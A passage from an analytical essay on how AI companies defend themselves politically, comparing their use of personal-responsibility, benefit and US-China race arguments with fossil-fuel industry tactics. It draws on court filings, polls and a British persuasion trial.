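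There is also some evidence that the frame discourages political action. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment by Palm and colleagues in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to support candidates who favour climate action and less willing to change their own behaviour.

### Terms of service

OpenAI used the personal responsibility defence after the death of Adam Raine. In its November 2025 court filing, the company blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused Raine of deliberately working around the safety filters. The company did not publicise the filing, and its blog post that day was more sympathetic. Cigarette companies had also blamed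 smokers mainly in court.

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work. The terms of use show that OpenAI had foreseen that people might talk to ChatGPT about suicide, which makes it harder for the company to call such use unforeseeable.

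No published experiment seems to have tested the personal responsibility defence on the public in an AI case. It will probably persuade people most when the user was an adult who knew what they were doing, and least when the user was a child. The Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google even though the companies blamed Kaley's parents for her depression.

The defence also covers only harm that customers do to themselves. When a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the criminal is to blame, but the pensioner never agreed to any terms of service and may reasonably ask why the tool was so easy to misuse. In the Hugging Face attack, no customer was to blame, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

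### Speaking for the poor

Energy companies have argued that their opponents would keep people poor. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, asked shareholders in 2013, "What good is it to save the planet if humanity suffers?" The following year the coal company Peabody Energy launched a campaign, "Advanced Energy for Life", in which it called energy poverty the world's greatest crisis and coal the answer to it. Britain's advertising regulator ruled that the phrase "clean coal" in one of Peabody's advertisements was misleading. At the time, Peabody sold most of its coal to American power stations, whose customers already had electricity.

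Supran and Oreskes found the same contrast in ExxonMobil's opinion pieces. The pieces described concrete benefits of energy, such as lighted homes and higher living standards, but described the harm vaguely as "risk".

Development economists agree with part of the claim. In 2014 Todd Moss and Benjamin Leo of the Center for Global Development estimated that $10 billion of American public finance could bring electricity to about 60 million more people if it could pay for gas plants as well as renewables. India connected nearly all its households to electricity while generating most of its power from coal. A rich country that burns gas at home but refuses to finance a gas plant in Ghana can fairly be accused of hypocrisy.

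But the economists' figures give the companies' argument little support. Moss calculated that if sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, tripled its electricity use and generated all the extra power from gas, global emissions would rise by less than 1 percent. In 2011 the International Energy Agency estimated that giving everyone basic modern energy by 2030 would add about 0.7 percent. If ending energy poverty requires so little extra fuel, it can't justify burning anything like the 2,795 gigatons in McKibben's calculation.

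Poor households lack more than fuel. The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered subsidised grid connections to randomly chosen households in 150 Kenyan communities. Few were willing to pay anything close to the cost, and those who were connected were not much better off a year or more later. Taryn Dinkelman, however, found that electrification in rural South Africa helped more women find work. Electricity can reduce poverty, but another coal mine may do nothing for a village that can't afford a grid connection.

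AI's defenders make the same kind of argument about medicine. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called it "a form of murder" when people die because someone stopped the development of AI that could have saved them. This casts critics as killers, much as the energy-access argument cast Peabody's critics as the people who kept villages dark. Like the example of the cancer patient who dies waiting for a drug, the accusation works better against a ban on all AI than against a limit on superintelligence.

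### Hospital waiting lists

The best test of an argument from benefits is a British randomised trial of 2,004 adults, carried out in February 2026 and described in Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). About a sixth read nothing, and the others each read one argument for AI (126 to 144 words in the versions Teneo sets out). All participants then said whether they supported or opposed the increasing use of AI in the UK.

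| Argument | Support for more AI | Difference from those who read nothing | Found the argument believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | | |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | +11 points | 64% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | +7 points | 57% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% | +3 points | 56% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% | +1 point | 43% |
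| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 45% | 0 points | 63% |

Only the public services argument made a statistically significant difference, and the result would still be significant after a standard correction for testing five arguments. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 7.6 points either way. The four-point gap between the public services argument and the one about everyday life could easily be chance, so the trial can't show that the public services argument is more persuasive.

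People who liked the winning argument mostly mentioned the health service, especially shorter waiting times and less paperwork for staff. The argument about safety was almost as believable, and 60 percent found it relevant to them, yet it didn't raise support. People may have agreed that regulation is a good idea without seeing it as a reason to want more AI. The argument could also have reminded them of the dangers.

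Teneo sells communications advice, so it benefits from the finding that companies misjudge their audience. Only about one in five of the 502 technology professionals it surveyed picked the public services argument as the most persuasive to the public, roughly what guessing would produce. Still, Teneo's randomised trial is better evidence than Engagious's focus groups, in which an optimistic script did badly. The results are compatible, since most of Teneo's optimistic arguments also had little effect.

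Teneo did not blame users or mention China in any of its arguments. Its closest argument to the race with China was the "global success story", that Britain could not "afford to sit it out" and should take on global rivals. Teneo also did not ask what people thought of the AI companies. Someone could want the health service to use AI while believing that OpenAI is endangering everyone, much as a Republican may want more oil and still want Exxon to face trial.

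### The race with China

The third counter-frame, the race with China, is the one AI companies use most readily in Washington. In a 2024 article for the *Washington Post*, Sam Altman presented the future as a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian version. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect its right to train on copyrighted work. It warned that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". The race with China had become a response to novelists who object to such training, as well as to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

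Officials make the China argument on the companies' behalf, which they rarely do with the other two. The administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Two months earlier, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat had asked Vice President JD Vance whether America should pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might carry on, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

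Political committees also used the China argument. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. A super PAC is an American committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. When Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target, it said his New York bill on AI safety would help China win.

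In Bores's Democratic primary, one of Leading the Future's advertisements instead attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The attack was odd, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the committee's backers. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024, when its committee Fairshake spent more than $130 million, largely on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency.

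The committee's strategists probably didn't think the race with China would win over Manhattan Democrats, since they didn't use it. This is only indirect evidence of how persuasive the argument is, because any campaign picks the issue its audience cares about most. But it suggests the argument was meant mainly for legislators. The spending can also influence politicians who never hear the argument, since a legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to propose a similar bill.

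### Workers or winning

American voters seem less persuaded by the race argument. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* includes a survey of 6,594 people on 11 March 2026. Fifty-eight percent thought it was more important for the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". Twenty percent preferred incentives for the companies so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if the companies profited while eliminating American jobs. The other 22 percent were unsure. Trump voters also favoured helping workers, by 50 percent to 24.

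In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, objected that the survey's question assumes a conflict between workers and companies and ignores evidence that new technology tends to raise living standards. It also pointed out that Blue Rose's final slide ranks videos by how much they increase support for Democrats.

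ITIF is right about the question. The first option burdens technology companies and the second burdens people like the respondent, so it is surprising that only 58 percent chose the first. The question also refers to "the rest of the world" without naming China, which may weaken the appeal of winning the race. In Stone's British survey, Reform voters cared much more about developing national AI when the question mentioned China.

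ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker. It says that Blue Rose took a "rigged" economy as given and then presented the 64 percent who agreed as confirmation. But Blue Rose asked that question in a different survey, in December, and offered the alternative that America is mostly fair. The language ITIF objects to comes from slides written for readers.

Two other polls found support for caution, but neither used quite the right question. Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted safety rules even if the rules slowed development, while only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded to help America compete with China, so the group had little reason to want this result. However, the question didn't ask respondents to assume that China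 would carry on at full speed.

A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, came closer. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option also included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it offered protection from the same rivals that the fast option was meant to beat.

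Pollsters with no stake in the answer seem not to have asked whether America should slow down even if China doesn't, or whether the two countries should sign an agreement to slow down together. A fair survey would put each question to a different random half of the sample, because someone could easily say no to the first and yes to the second.

Outside America, the race argument is harder to make because many people distrust both countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. The European Union, which neither government treats as its main rival, was trusted most, at 53 percent.

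### Does the argument hold?

China's developers are real competitors, so the claim isn't an invention like Mulliner's German shipbuilding plan. It is strongest as an argument against America slowing down alone. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries race, 9 percent if only America slows down and 2 percent if both do. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk by one percentage point and give up America's lead, while an agreement would reduce it by eight points and leave the lead roughly unchanged. A good argument against slowing down alone can therefore also be an argument for negotiating.

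Critics also say that a country in the lead can slow down a little without being overtaken. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In theory, America could use that time to work on safety. But Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead, so he would need China's agreement or some way to hold China back.

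He proposes to do the latter by denying China advanced chips, and in January 2026 he compared selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the race and blamed Western regulation, yet he has lobbied to sell chips to Chinese customers. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that his government does not believe losing the race would mean enslavement.

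The same check works for the other defences. A company that sincerely blames misuse should welcome rules that make misuse harder, and a coal company that worries about energy poverty should be glad when solar panels bring power to a village. A company that opposes the remedy its own argument calls for probably has another reason for making the argument, though the argument may still be true.

The more radical critics deny that the race has a prize. If nobody can control superintelligence, as Yampolskiy believes, it doesn't matter which country builds it first, and China's leaders have as much reason to fear it as America's. This argument depends on the danger being real and on Chinese leaders believing in it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will worry only about losing the lead.

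The claim that Beijing would never accept limits on AI has become harder to defend, though it is not disproved. China already requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities before release, mostly to control the chatbots' output. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went a little further at their summit in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither side promised to slow down. The day after Washington announced the talks,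 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Supporters of an agreement can point out that Washington and Moscow also began with a channel for emergencies. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. By then, satellites could count missile silos. Inspectors could likewise find the largest data centres by their size and power use, but nobody has yet shown how to check what a rival is training inside them.
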